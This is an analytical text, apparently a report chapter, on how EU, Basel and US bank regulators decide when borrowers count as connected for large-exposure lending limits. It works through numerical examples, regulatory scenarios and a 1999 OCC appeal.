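The 2009 CEBS guidelines treated two borrowers as connected only if the failure of one would cause the other "substantial, existence-threatening repayment difficulties". In 2016, the EBA proposed shortening this to "repayment difficulties", and most respondents to its question about the change asked it to keep the old wording.

The change matters for a borrower that would struggle for a while and then recover. Suppose a brewery's biggest customer fails. The brewery misses two loan payments, finds new customers and catches up six months later. The brewery and its customer were not connected under the old wording, but they are under the new wording, even though the brewery eventually repays the loan in full.

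Banks argued that "repayment difficulties" was vague and did not mean the same as default. They said the Basel Committee wanted to capture only links that threaten default, and some proposed counting only difficulties that "would make default highly probable". They also expected that loan officers would have more work and that the membership of groups would keep changing. The EUF (2016), a federation for the factoring industry, which advances money to businesses against their unpaid invoices, objected to any widening of the dependence test. The test affects factoring especially because, in one common arrangement, a large company promotes financing for its own suppliers, so the factoring firm's clients may all depend on the same buyer.

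The EBA kept the new wording because it matches the definition in the EU's main banking law. It added that respondents had given no evidence of disproportionate costs. To meet their concerns, it clarified that a bank need not group two clients if it can show that one's failure would not cause the other funding or repayment difficulties. This helps borrowers that would have no difficulties at all but not the brewery, so it doesn't answer the main objection.

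The Basel text gives both sides some support. The Basel Committee's general principle covers borrowers that would all "very likely fail", and its guarantee criterion requires a likely default. Yet its definition of interdependence refers only to "funding or repayment difficulties". The EBA therefore had a firm legal basis, but the banks had a point about the purpose of the limit, since a late payment costs a bank far less than a default. The best argument for the lower test is that when a borrower first misses a payment, nobody can be sure it will recover.

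The dispute resumed in 2017, when the EBA decided that the same definition should apply in other parts of banking law, including rules that give small-business loans favourable treatment. The European Banking Federation, a lobby group for banks, warned in its *Response to consultation on the scope of the draft Guidelines* that broader use of the dependence criteria would mean "a significant operational effort". Other respondents argued that a worst-case definition did not belong in capital rules, which deal with average losses. The EBA replied that this difference did not justify having two concepts of the same risk. But it reduced the workload by raising the threshold for intensive investigation from 2% of a bank's eligible capital to the Basel figure of 5% of Tier 1 capital.

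In 2022, one respondent again proposed grouping borrowers only when the dependent one would be highly likely to default. The EBA answered that the probability of default does not matter because the limit guards against the largest possible loss. The EBA seems to have confused two probabilities. The limit rightly disregards how likely a borrower is to fail in the first place, but whether two borrowers are connected depends on how likely the second is to fail if the first does. A bank can't apply the Basel principle without estimating this second probability.

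The lower test may have led banks to group more borrowers. In data from more than 200 banks, connected groups made up a steady share of reported clients and exposures until the end of 2018, and a growing share from 2019, when the guidelines took effect. The EBA suggests that banks had begun to look harder for connections. The new wording could also have contributed, but the figures do not separate the two effects.

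### Shared regions and industries

Borrowers are not connected merely because they work in the same region or industry, as the Commission confirms in the preamble to its regulation. Suppose a bank lends to two fish processors in the same port. Both may fail if fish stocks collapse, but the bank does not have to group them for that reason. The EBA leaves that risk to the supervisor's separate review of concentration risk. The bank must group them if both sell most of their fish to one supermarket chain that they cannot replace, because the chain's failure would bring down both.

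The boundary is not always this clear. An early EBA draft also listed borrowers that rely on the same small set of customers. Respondents objected that this could turn whole regions or industries into a single risk, and the EBA removed it. One respondent asked whether two people who repay separate loans from wages paid by the same employer have the same source of repayment. The EBA's published reply did not address the question. The replaceability test suggests that they usually do not, because people can find other jobs. In a town with only one large employer, however, they may not find them in time.

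## How are single links built into groups?

The control and dependence tests examine links between borrowers one at a time, but the limit applies to whole groups, so a bank still has to decide whose loans to add together. European regulators ask where financial trouble might start and group the borrowers it would reach from there, rather than treating each linked pair as a separate group or merging everyone with a link to anyone else.

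The Basel standard does not say how its two tests combine. The EBA explains how single links form groups through short scenarios in which letters stand for borrowers, and Britain's PRA uses nearly the same ones. In April 2026 the EBA deleted the parts of its guidelines that the European Commission's regulation had replaced, but it kept the scenarios, which now illustrate how the regulation applies (EBA 2026).

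### Several borrowers that rely on one

In scenario E1, companies B, C and D each depend economically on A, and the bank lends to all four. A might be a shipyard, and the others might make parts that only this shipyard buys. Suppose the bank has Tier 1 capital of 1,000, and therefore a limit of 250, and lends 70 to each company. If it paired each supplier with the shipyard, it would have three groups of 140. The EBA instead requires one group of four, whose total of 280 exceeds the limit. The suppliers may have no dealings with one another, but the shipyard's failure would cause all three to fail.

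Scenario E2 is the same except that the bank has not lent to the shipyard. If the bank knows that the three suppliers depend on the shipyard, it must still group them, without the shipyard, with a total exposure of 210. Someone asked the EBA in 2022 what happens when only one of a bank's customers depends on an outsider. The EBA replied that banks do not report group members to which they have no exposure, which in effect leaves the customer as a single borrower.

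### Chains and overlaps

Financial trouble can also pass through several borrowers in turn. In scenario E4, D depends on C, C on B, and B on A. Suppose A is a supermarket chain and B is a dairy that sells nearly all its milk to A. C is a farm that supplies only the dairy, and D is a feed merchant that depends on the farm's orders. If the supermarket chain fails, the dairy, the farm and the merchant may then fail one by one.

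The bank must group all four, even though the supermarket chain would hardly be affected if the merchant closed. The EBA says that treating them as three separate pairs "would not be appropriate". If the bank had lent 80 to each business, each pair would total 160, well within the limit, but all four together would total 320.

When banks worried about group size, the EBA told them that a group ends where the contagion ends. If the farm could easily sell its milk to another dairy, the supermarket chain and the dairy would form one group, and the farm and the merchant would form another.

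The result is different in Scenario E3, where C depends on both A and B, which are unconnected. C might be an engineering firm that sells half its output to each and could not survive the loss of either. The bank must put A and C in one group and B and C in another, but it need not group all three. If it lends 150 to A, 150 to B and 90 to C, its loans to each group total 240. The bank has lent 390 altogether, but no single failure would cost it that much, because B would survive if A and C failed.

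This works only because C's own failure would harm neither customer, a condition the PRA states explicitly. If C made a component that A could not operate without, B's failure would cause C to fail, and C's failure would cause A to fail. The bank would have to group all three, and its exposure of 390 would be far over the limit.

### When control and dependence meet

The four scenarios labelled C/E combine the two kinds of link. In C/E 1, A controls A1 and A2, B controls B1, and B1 depends economically on A2. For example, A might be the parent of a construction group and A2 its house-building company. B, an unrelated investor, might own B1, a window maker that sells almost all its windows to A2.

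The EBA requires two groups. One contains A, A1, A2 and B1, because if A ran into trouble, it could take cash out of A2, which would then stop buying windows. The other contains B and B1. B stays out of A's group because it may be able to survive losing the window maker.

In C/E 2, the house builder (A2) also depends on the window maker (B1), perhaps because nobody else makes windows that fit its houses. B's failure could now reach A2 through B1, so A2 belongs to B's group as well as A's. The PRA forms the same groups, but the reason it gives is that trouble at A2 would probably cause trouble for B as well as B1, rather than that trouble at B would reach A2. If the PRA's reason were right, A's failure would reach B too, and B would belong in A's group, where the PRA does not put it.

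In C/E 3, the link is one-way again, and B1 has two subsidiaries, B2 and B3. Trouble at B1 would spread to the companies it controls, which the EBA calls "downstream contagion". B2 and B3 therefore belong to both groups, because the failure of either A or B could spread to them through B1.

Upstream contagion spreads from a subsidiary to its owner, and the EBA tells banks to assume it only if the owner depends economically on that subsidiary. In C/E 4, B1 makes up so much of B's business that B could not manage without it. A's failure would therefore also reach B, so all seven companies form one group.

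The treatment differs because control gives a parent rights over its subsidiary, while a subsidiary can't normally make its parent hand over money. A parent may still choose to help, and one respondent to the EBA's 2022 consultation wanted banks to take account of the support that a group might give its subsidiaries. Such support could stop the contagion if B kept the window maker alive until it found new customers, or spread it if B ruined itself in the attempt. The EBA replied only that banks must also assess upstream contagion, which deals with the second possibility. A bank that wanted to count on B's support would probably need evidence that B had both the money and a firm obligation to pay, since an owner with no such obligation can walk away.

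Many banks opposed combining the two tests. More than half of those who answered the EBA's question about it in 2016 saw no economic or legal justification. The wording of EU law gave them some support, since it defines economic dependence as a link between clients "between whom there is no relationship of control". The EBA replied that control is a very strong form of dependence, and that keeping the tests apart would produce "overly (and artificially) narrow" groups. The 2009 guidelines from the EBA's predecessor had been less explicit, and some banks had concluded that they should combine the tests only in exceptional cases.

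One respondent suggested that banks first find all the control groups and then check for economic dependence only among the remaining borrowers. This would save work, but in C/E 1 the bank would miss the window maker's reliance on the house builder, because all five companies already belong to a control group. Another respondent feared that combining the tests would create very large groups. That can happen, as C/E 4 shows, but only if each company would pass its trouble on to the next.

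### A general rule

Neither regulator gives a general formula for these results. The formula below is an interpretation with no official standing, but it produces the same groups as the scenarios.

The links can be drawn as a diagram with a point for every party, including any that the bank has not lent to. An arrow runs from *s* to *v* if trouble at *s* would probably cause *v* funding or repayment difficulties. Control therefore gives an arrow from the parent to the subsidiary, and economic dependence gives one from a company to each company that relies on it, such as from the shipyard to its suppliers in the shipyard example.

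The group for a source *s* is *s* itself and everyone that a path of arrows leads to from *s*. Call this group *R*(*s*), the bank's exposure to each member *E*(*v*), and its Tier 1 capital *T*. The limit then requires that, for every possible source *s*,

$$\sum_{v \in R(s)} E(v) \le 0.25\,T$$

The bank supposes that one party is in trouble, follows the arrows forwards, and adds up its exposures to everyone they lead to. It repeats this for each party. An outsider can be a source, but it adds nothing to the sum because the bank has no exposure to it.

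| Scenario | Arrows | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | A → B, A → C, A → D | A, B, C, D |
| E2 | As in E1, with no loan to A | B, C, D |
| E3 | A → C, B → C | A, C |
| | | B, C |
| E4 | A → B → C → D | A, B, C, D |
| C/E 1 | A → A1, A → A2 → B1, B → B1 | A, A1, A2, B1 |
| | | B, B1 |
| C/E 2 | As in C/E 1, plus B1 → A2 | A, A1, A2, B1 |
| | | B, B1, A2 |
| C/E 3 | As in C/E 1, plus B1 → B2, B1 → B3 | A, A1, A2, B1, B2, B3 |
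| | | B, B1, B2, B3 |
| C/E 4 | As in C/E 3, plus B1 → B | A, A1, A2, B, B1, B2, B3 |

The table leaves out any group that lies wholly inside a larger one. In the chain of scenario E4, for example, starting from B gives a group of B, C and D. The bank doesn't need to check this group separately, because its total can exceed the limit only if the whole chain's total does too.

The formula also fits the EBA's scenario of two people who each own half of three companies. Suppose one owner, P1, dominates the companies in practice, and trouble could spread to P1 from the other owner, P2. The EBA requires one group of all five and no separate group for P1. The formula gives the same result, because everyone that P1's trouble would reach is already in P2's group. If the owners are independent but either could bring down the companies, the EBA requires two overlapping groups, one for each owner, and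 the formula produces the same two groups.

The optional split for state-owned companies is an exception. Without it, the arrows from a government to every company it owns would put them all in one group.

A bank could still miss a dependency if it drew arrows only between companies that deal directly with each other. Suppose a haulier works equally for two factories and could survive the loss of either, but not both, so neither factory has an arrow to it. If both factories depend on the same mine, the mine's failure would close both and ruin the haulier. The bank should therefore draw an arrow from the mine to the haulier, even though the two have never done business.

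The formula can also group too many borrowers, because trouble may weaken as it spreads. Suppose a retailer's failure would make a clothing factory miss a few loan payments and then recover. The factory's button supplier would fail if the factory closed for good, but could easily cope with a few bad months there. Arrows run from the retailer to the factory and from the factory to the supplier, so the formula puts all three in one group. Under the EBA's principle, the contagion stops at the factory and the supplier stays out of the retailer's group. A bank should therefore check whether the trouble would still be serious at the end of each path the formula finds.

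### What the choice of method does to the total

Suppose the bank with Tier 1 capital of 1,000 has lent 60 to A, 50 to A1, 60 to A2, 70 to B and 90 to B1, and that the links are those of C/E 1. Its total depends on how it forms the groups:

| Method | Group | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Following the arrows | A, A1, A2, B1 | 260 |
| | B, B1 | 160 |
| Keeping each kind of link separate | A, A1, A2 | 170 |
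| | A2, B1 | 150 |
| | B, B1 | 160 |
| Merging everyone with a link | A, A1, A2, B, B1 | 330 |

The bank is 10 over its limit of 250. It would miss this if it kept the links separate, because each of the three resulting groups is well within the limit. The EBA rejects that method for this scenario because it would leave B1 out of A's group, even though A's failure would spread to B1.

Merging everyone also gives the wrong answer. The bank would lose 330 only if A and B both failed, but neither one's failure would cause the other's, and the limit is not meant to cover separate failures.

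The merged total could also mislead the bank about how to reduce its risk. If B repaid its whole loan, the merged total would fall from 330 to 260, which looks like progress. But the bank could still lose 260 if A failed, as before. To get back within the limit, the bank needs to collect 10 from A, A1, A2 or B1. Collecting it from B1 would reduce the risk from both A and B.

The same loans give different totals in the other scenarios. For C/E 3 and C/E 4, suppose the bank has also lent 20 each to B2 and B3:

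| Scenario | Exposure if trouble starts at A | Exposure if trouble starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| C/E 1 | 260 | 160 |
| C/E 2 | 260 | 220 |
| C/E 3 | 300 | 200 |
| C/E 4 | 370 | 200 |

The bank's loans are the same in the last two rows, but its largest exposure rises by 70 because of a single judgement, that B could not survive without B1. Banks therefore have a reason to look closely at how much of an owner's business one subsidiary provides, though they may also be tempted not to.

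### Why one loan can count in two groups

Several respondents to the EBA's 2016 consultation objected that overlapping groups would count some loans twice. This is not a problem for the limit, because the bank compares each group with it separately. In the example of the engineering firm that depends on two customers, the firm's loan of 90 is part of both groups of 240. The groups add up to 480, more than the 390 the bank has lent, but the bank never uses that total.

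The loan belongs in both groups because either customer's failure would put it at risk. If the bank counted it only with A, its exposure to B would appear to be 150, and it could lend B another 100. B's failure would then cost the bank 250 on B and 90 on the engineering firm, or 340 in all.

A borrower that depends on two others uses up the bank's room for lending faster. If the bank lent the engineering firm another 20, both groups would rise to 260 and exceed the limit. The firm counts in both groups because the failure of either borrower it depends on would ruin it, though this may seem hard on the firm.

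Respondents had a better point about record-keeping. They said overlapping groups would make exposures harder to monitor and might leave a bank unsure which parent company to use when assigning a credit rating. A computer system that files each customer under a single parent can't represent the window maker in C/E 1 correctly. The EBA replied that it is normal for a client to belong to several groups. That answers the objection about the limit, but banks may still have to change their systems.

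### Does EU law require larger groups?

The scenarios are only guidance. The binding text is Article 3 of the European Commission's regulation, which has been in force since 8 July 2024 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Published in OJ Delegated Regulation supplementing the CRR*, 2024). The article's first paragraph, read literally, could group together more borrowers than the scenarios do.

The paragraph starts with a control group, such as a parent and its subsidiary, and adds any outsider that is "connected to one or more of the persons" in it through economic dependence. It does not specify whether the outsider must depend on the group member or the other way around.

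Suppose a holding company owns a bakery, and the bakery sells nearly all its bread to one independent retailer. The bank has lent 70 to the holding company, 80 to the bakery and 120 to the retailer. The scenarios' approach puts the retailer and the bakery in one group of 200, and the holding company and the bakery in another of 150. But the bakery is connected to the holding company through ownership and to the retailer through economic dependence, so a literal reader could put all three in one group of 270. The bank would then be over its limit of 250, even though neither the retailer's failure nor the holding company's would bring down the other.

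In C/E 1, the literal reading would add A2 to B's group, because A2 is connected to B1. The group's total would rise from 160 to 220, the same as in C/E 2, and it would no longer matter whether the house builder depended on the window maker.

The second paragraph of Article 3, however, suggests that the outsider in the first paragraph must be the one that depends on the control group. It refers to an outsider that already belongs to another group as "that economically dependent person". It then brings in everyone the outsider controls and everyone who depends on it. In C/E 3, this adds B2 and B3 to A's group but leaves out B, which neither depends on B1 nor is controlled by it. In C/E 4, B does depend on B1, so it joins. Both results match the groups in the scenarios.

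The regulation's preamble contains a similar tension. One sentence says that when members of different control groups are linked through economic dependence, "all those persons" should form "one overall group of connected clients". Read alone, this could mean merging both groups completely, which would give the total of 330 in C/E 1. The next sentence, however, limits the overall group to the control group, the people or companies that depend on it, and anyone those dependants control, which excludes B.

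The narrower reading also has a gap. Suppose the bakery also owns a delivery company. The retailer's failure would bring down the bakery, which would probably drain the delivery company before closing, so all three should be in one group. But if Article 3 covers only outsiders that depend on a control group, it does not cover the retailer, which depends on nobody. A bank could still group all three under Article 2, whose general definition of economic dependence covers any others that one party's problems would probably affect. The undirected wording of Article 3 would cover this case without relying on Article 2, but it would also bring in the holding company.

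The scenarios are probably the better guide to what the regulation means. The EBA wrote in 2022 that it had moved this part of its guidelines into the draft regulation "without substantial changes", and those guidelines had limited upstream contagion to owners that depend on their subsidiary. The 2026 consolidated guidelines also present the scenarios as illustrations of the regulation.

The literal reading also fits poorly with Article 3's exception, which, like those for control and dependence, is meant for exceptional cases. A bank would need it whenever a customer's subsidiary had one dominant buyer, which is not unusual. But the article is binding, unlike the scenarios, so a bank that is within its limit only on the narrower reading would be wise to settle the point with its supervisor before lending more.

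## How do United States rules draw the line differently?

American rules for connecting borrowers rely more on fixed percentages than European rules do, and leave less to banks' judgment. They also set two separate limits. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, limits the exposures of the largest banking groups under a rule that resembles the Basel standard. An older rule limits how much each national bank (a bank with a federal charter) may lend to one borrower, and it combines borrowers on quite different grounds. A large group that owns a national bank must comply with both.

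### The Federal Reserve's limits for the largest banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to limit how much large banking groups could lose if a single company failed. The Federal Reserve (2018) issued its final rule after proposals in 2011, 2012 and 2016. The rule sets the same limits as Basel, 25% of Tier 1 capital, or 15% between the very largest institutions.

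Under this rule, a company and everything that shares its consolidated accounts always count as one counterparty. To save work, a bank has to look for other connections only when its exposure to a counterparty is above 5% of its Tier 1 capital. The bank must then check whether that counterparty is connected to any of its other counterparties, however small its exposures to them.

The rule's current text, in eCFR's *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits* (2018), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, lists five signs of economic interdependence. They follow the Basel criteria closely but put numbers on two that Basel leaves to judgement:

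| Link | Federal Reserve | Basel |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts or spending | 50% or more | 50% or more |
| Guarantee | Equal to 50% or more of the bank's exposure to the guarantor | Guarantor would probably default if it had to pay |
| Output sold to one buyer | 25% or more, if hard to replace | A significant part, if hard to replace |
| Same source of repayment | If neither has other sufficient income | If neither has other sufficient income |
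| Same main funder | If no alternative exists | If no alternative exists |

In the Federal Reserve's example, a bank has an exposure of 5.5% of its Tier 1 capital to a car maker and 1.5% to a tyre maker that sells the car maker all its output. The first exposure is above 5%, so the bank must look for connections, and the tyre maker meets both the receipts test and the output test. The bank must therefore count the two as one exposure of 7.0%. If each exposure were 4.5%, the bank would not have to look for connections.

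A bank that finds any one of the five signs must combine the borrowers, even if it believes the dependent borrower would survive the other's failure. The only exception is temporary relief, which the bank must request in writing from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve may grant it if the dependent borrower could promptly change its business relationships and the relief is in the public interest. In the EU, the bank itself judges whether the borrowers should be combined and must be able to defend that judgement.

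The printer and the farmer from the discussion of Basel's 50% threshold fare differently under the US rules. The printer gets 40% of its receipts from one publisher, which is too little to meet the receipts test. But it also sells the publisher more than 25% of its output, so the bank must combine the two if the publisher would be hard to replace. The farmer sells 60% of the harvest to a mill, which meets the receipts test. The farmer could easily find another buyer, but that test has no exception for replaceable customers. To avoid combining the farmer and the mill, the bank would have to apply for relief, and it would probably have a good case.

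The guarantee test is the weakest of the five. The Federal Reserve wanted something "more concrete and more formulaic" than a prediction of whether the guarantor would default, so it compares the guarantee with the bank's exposure to the guarantor. That ratio is a poor measure of whether the guarantor can pay. Suppose a bank has an exposure of 100 to a very rich company that has guaranteed 60 of another borrower's debt. The bank must combine the two borrowers, although the company could easily pay the 60. Now suppose the guarantor is a small company with only 20 in savings, and the bank's exposure to it is 200. The same guarantee falls below the threshold, although a claim would probably ruin the company.

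### The two control tests

Above the same 5% threshold, a bank must also apply two control tests. One party controls another if it has 25% or more of any class of voting shares, or if it controls the election of a majority of the board "in any manner". In the Federal Reserve's example, a bank sponsors an investment fund and has less than 25% of the fund's votes, but can appoint most of its directors. A lender with exposures of 6.5% to the sponsor and 2.0% to the fund must count them as a single exposure of 8.5%.

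The 25% test catches many shareholders whom the Basel majority test would miss. Under the 25% test, a company can have several controllers, some of whom may be passive investors who could never make the company hand over its cash. A lender can ask the Federal Reserve to disregard such a link, but again cannot disregard it on its own authority.

### What the banks objected to

A few commenters on the 2016 proposal supported the tests for connected counterparties, but the large majority called them highly subjective and said banks would struggle to get the necessary information from customers. Some wanted the Federal Reserve to drop the tests and rely on consolidated accounts alone. Others asked for a "reasonable inquiry" standard, under which a bank would comply if it investigated in good faith. Commenters also objected to a requirement that banks combine their exposures to a person and that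 person's close relatives, which they said could mean tracking family ties among millions of customers.

The Federal Reserve kept both sets of tests but made them easier to apply. It had planned to use the 5% threshold only for the economic interdependence tests, but extended it to the control tests. It also reduced the number of control tests to two, rewrote the guarantee test and created the procedure for relief. Banks now have to treat family members as one borrower only if the exposure to one person exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital.

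The proposal had also treated any company in which a counterparty held 25% of the votes or equity as part of that counterparty. Banks argued this was too broad, and the Federal Reserve replaced it with the consolidated-accounts test. The concession is limited, because the 25% voting test still applies to exposures above 5%.

To estimate the remaining burden, the Federal Reserve examined supervisory data on the largest American banks. Since 2012, there had been only about 20 exposures a year above 5% of Tier 1 capital across all these banks, though the data did not measure exposure exactly as the new rule does. The figure suggests that banks will rarely have to start an investigation, but it is a weaker guide to the work each one involves. A bank with a large exposure to a car maker may have to check hundreds of other customers to find suppliers that depend on the car maker. *Banks still face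 risk of Fed disapproval on exposure limits* quotes someone who still expected the final tests to be "operationally intensive and potentially burdensome".

The Federal Reserve last amended the tests in December 2018. The changes to the regulation containing them that are listed in a November 2026 bulletin concern stress testing (Federal Reserve, 2026). Berry (2026) reported in October, in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, that the Federal Reserve also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. That might change which banks the limits cover, but not how a covered bank identifies connected borrowers.

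### The national-bank limit and where the money goes

The limit for national banks applies to banks of all sizes. Under eCFR's *Lending Limits* (1995), a national bank may lend one borrower up to 15% of its "capital and surplus", a broader measure than Tier 1 that includes lower-grade capital and some reserves for bad loans. It may lend another 10% if easily sold collateral, such as listed shares, fully covers the extra amount. The rule is meant to protect banks, spread loans among borrowers and give people fair access to credit.

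A business that has reached its limit might ask a friend to borrow for it. The direct-benefit test prevents this. If a borrower passes on the proceeds of a loan, or anything bought with them, the bank must also treat the recipient as a borrower for the amount received.

Suppose a bank with capital and surplus of 1,000 can lend each borrower up to 150, and has lent 120 to a restaurant. It then lends 100 to the owner's sister, who gives the restaurant 60. The bank must now count 180 for the restaurant, which is over the limit, and still count the full 100 for the sister. If she had instead paid the restaurant 60 for a delivery van at a fair price, the restaurant's total would have stayed at 120, because the test exempts genuine arm's-length purchases of property, goods or services.

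The test applies whether or not either borrower's failure would hurt the other. The sister might earn a salary large enough to repay her loan whatever happened to the restaurant. The Federal Reserve's rule for the largest banks has a similar provision, which applies to exposures of any size and has no written exception for arm's-length purchases. The Basel criteria have no similar provision.

### When control alone is not enough

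A national bank must also combine borrowers that form a "common enterprise", which exists if any one of four tests is met:

1. The borrowers expect to repay from the same source, and neither has other income that would cover the loan and its other debts.
2. The borrowers are under common control, or one controls the other, and at least 50% of one borrower's annual receipts or spending comes from dealings with the other.
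3. The borrowers use their loans to buy a business in which they will together own more than 50% of the votes.
4. The regulator decides, on the facts of the case, that a common enterprise exists.

Under the first test, an employer does not count as a shared source of repayment merely because two people repay separate loans from the wages it pays them, even in a town with only one large employer. The EBA left this question unanswered.

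The second test departs furthest from Basel, because it requires control and dependence together where Basel needs only one of them. The results can be the reverse of what a European bank would expect:

| Borrowers | Basel | Federal Reserve | National-bank limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car maker and an independent tyre maker that sells it everything | One borrower, unless the tyre maker could find other buyers | One borrower, if either exposure is above 5% | Separate |
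| A parent and a subsidiary that rarely deal with each other | One borrower | One borrower | Separate |
| A company and a passive investor with 30% of its votes | Usually separate | One borrower, if either exposure is above 5% | Separate, unless they also meet the 50% test |

The tyre maker and the car maker have no common owner, so they fail the second test. They probably fail the first as well, since the tyre maker repays its loan from sales to the car maker, and the car maker repays its loan from sales to drivers. A national bank could lend each of them the full 15% unless the regulator stepped in.

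The 50% test can also miss the risk that a parent poses to its subsidiary, because it measures only what the companies have done in the past year. Receipts and spending include dividends and loans within the group, so a holding company that lives on one subsidiary's dividends meets the test. But a parent in financial trouble may take cash out of a subsidiary that has never paid it a dividend.

A separate cap limits a bank's ordinary loans to a corporate group, meaning a person or company and all its majority-owned subsidiaries, to 50% of the bank's capital and surplus. If a bank with capital and surplus of 1,000 lent 150 to a parent and 150 to each of four self-sufficient subsidiaries, every loan would be within the individual limit, but the total of 750 would be 250 over the cap. Under the Basel standard, a bank with Tier 1 capital of 1,000 could lend the same group only 250.

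The cap lets subsidiaries with separate finances borrow more in total than a single company could, but still limits that total because they might fail together. A loss of half its capital could leave a bank unable to carry on, so the cap protects the bank much less than the Basel limit does.

### Partnerships and governments

A loan to a partnership counts as a loan to every partner who is liable for its debts, because the bank could pursue each of them for the money. A loan to a partner does not normally count as a loan to the partnership, but it does if the partner borrowed the money to buy into the partnership, because the rules treat that purchase as meeting both the direct-benefit and the common-enterprise tests.

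A national bank can treat a foreign government and its agencies, such as a state railway and a state power company, as separate borrowers if each has enough income to service its debts and borrows for its normal business. The railway presumably fails the income condition if government support exceeds its other revenue. This test seems better reasoned than the EU's optional split for state-owned companies, which is available whether or not the companies can support themselves, but it is no better in a sovereign debt crisis.

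The Federal Reserve is stricter about American states. Its rule treats a state and all its agencies and cities as one counterparty, even though some commenters objected that the Fed had given no basis for this.

### Six loans invested in one company

A 1999 case shows how the national-bank tests work in practice. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, describes it in *Appeal of Potential Violation of the Legal Lending Limit (Second Quarter 1999)*. A bank made unsecured loans to six people, who invested the money in a new property development company they owned together. Bank examiners combined the six loans and cited the bank for exceeding its limit. The OCC's lawyers agreed, and the bank appealed to the agency's ombudsman.

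The bank argued that its lending was diversified, as the law intended, because it had judged each borrower's ability to repay separately and was not relying on the company for repayment. It also argued that only two of the six had voting rights, except in limited situations. Because the company was a limited liability company, in which votes need not match investments, the bank thought that earlier rulings on corporations and traditional partnerships should not apply.

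The ombudsman first applied the direct-benefit test. The loans benefited the company by providing its initial working capital. The investment was a genuine transaction, but the exemption for arm's-length purchases did not apply because the six had not bought property, goods or services from the company.

The ombudsman then applied the common-enterprise test for borrowers who buy a business together. The company's operating agreement made two of the owners managers with wide powers, but it also gave all six a vote on certain matters in proportion to their ownership. The ombudsman concluded that their voting interests matched their investments, which put the group well above 50%. Since meeting any one of the four tests is enough, the borrowers' separate ability to repay was irrelevant, and the ombudsman upheld the finding of a violation.

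The OCC did not publish the amounts, but suppose the bank had capital and surplus of 1,000 and lent each person 40. Each loan would be far below the limit of 150, but the combined 240 would exceed it. Under the Basel tests, the bank might have been able to treat the loans as separate, because if each borrower had enough other income, the company's failure would not have caused any of them to default.

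The bank's argument about contagion was therefore a good one, but the American rule does not depend on contagion alone. There is a practical case for the stricter approach, because a bank that wants to finance a project beyond its limit has an incentive to overestimate the investors' other income. If the project fails, all six investors become poorer at once. Examiners can also establish where the money went much more easily than whether six people could have repaid without the project. However, the rule also blocks some loans to investors who could easily have borne the loss.

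### Combining borrowers on the facts

Fixed thresholds give people a reason to stay just below them. An investor who wants to avoid the 25% control test could hold 24% of a company's votes and arrange for a friend to hold another 24%. American regulators can therefore combine borrowers that the numerical tests leave separate.

For national banks, this power is the fourth common-enterprise test. The Federal Reserve can find that counterparties are connected after considering any signs of interdependence it thinks relevant, or signs of control such as a voting agreement or a "controlling influence" over management. It can also order a bank to combine exposures to prevent evasion of the rule, even when the ordinary tests don't require it. Neither power has a minimum exposure, so both can apply to borrowers below the 5% threshold. Before using either power, the Federal Reserve must notify the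 bank and offer it a hearing.

Basel requires banks themselves to look for several of the signs that the Federal Reserve can consider. The American approach thus moves much of the judgement from the bank to the regulator. Banks get a short list that they can apply consistently, but the regulator has to notice the unusual cases, and it usually knows less about a borrower than the loan officer does.

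### When borrowers become connected after the loan

A bank can lend lawfully to two separate companies that later come to count as one borrower. Suppose a national bank with capital and surplus of 1,000 lends 100 to a bakery and 100 to a flour mill. A single investor then buys both, and the mill starts selling most of its flour to the bakery. The companies now form a common enterprise, and their combined debt of 200 exceeds the bank's limit of 150 for one borrower.

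A loan that was within the limit when the bank made it becomes "nonconforming", not a violation, if the borrowers later merge or form a common enterprise, or if the bank's capital falls. The bank must make reasonable efforts to get back within the limit, for example by selling part of a loan to another bank, but has no fixed deadline. It need not act if doing so would be unsafe, as it might be if demanding early repayment would bankrupt the mill. If the collateral for a loan loses value, however, the bank normally has only 30 days to correct the problem.

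If the bank's reasonable efforts fail, it may renew the loan without the renewal counting as a new loan. The renewal does count as new if the bank lends more money or replaces the original borrower, or if the regulator decides that the renewal was a way of evading the limit.

A binding written commitment to lend gets similar protection. It counts towards the limit from the day the bank makes it, together with the borrower's existing loans and commitments. If the total was within the limit on that day, the commitment normally remains valid. But if the bank makes a further loan that takes the borrower over the limit, the excess commitments lose this protection, starting with the most recent. The bank can then advance money under them only if there is room under the limit at the time.

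The Federal Reserve gives the largest banks a shorter grace period. If a bank exceeds its limit because two counterparties merge, the Federal Reserve will normally take no enforcement action for 90 days, as long as the bank makes reasonable efforts to correct the breach. During that time, the bank needs special permission to extend further credit to that counterparty in breach of the rule. The grace period also covers an "unforeseen and abrupt change" in a counterparty's status. A supplier that slowly comes to rely on one customer fits neither description. The bank would then depend on the Federal Reserve's discretion, so it has good reason to track such a supplier's sales before they reach the threshold.

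## What happens when a bank does not see the connection?

A bank can group two borrowers only if it knows what links them. If it misses the link, it counts one risk as two, and its figures look sound until both borrowers fail. No rule can ensure that a bank finds every link, so regulators have had to decide how hard it must look and what it must assume about what it can't find out.

Regulators let a bank treat two borrowers as separate if it has searched properly and found no link between them. But if a bank has put money into a fund and can't tell which companies the fund has invested in, it must treat all but the smallest holdings as if they were in one company.

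### How hard a bank must look

The Basel standard, like the American rule, requires a bank to check for economic interdependence once its exposure to a counterparty exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital. For a bank with Tier 1 capital of 1,000, the threshold is 50. A loan of 60 can't endanger this bank by itself, but the borrower may belong to a connected group whose combined loans can.

European and American regulators use the same 5% threshold differently. The EBA (2026) expects a bank to identify every control relationship among its clients and to look into possible economic dependencies, however small the loans. Above 5%, the bank must do "extensive research" that reaches beyond its own clients. The Federal Reserve does not require a bank to search for connections below 5%.

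A threshold applied to each borrower can miss a group of many small ones. Suppose the bank lends 45 to each of seven firms that depend on the same shipyard, and nothing to the shipyard. The seven loans total 315, well over the limit of 250, but none exceeds the threshold of 50, so under the American rule the bank would have no duty to look for the link. A European bank would still have to use any readily available information, such as the firms' own business plans.

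The 5% threshold does offer some protection, because borrowers who each owe less than 5% of a bank's capital can together exceed the 25% limit only if there are at least six of them. Six firms that all depend on one company, each owing nearly 5% of a large bank's capital, are probably rare in ordinary business. But someone who wants to get round the limit can easily create such firms, as the owner of Baoshang Bank did in China.

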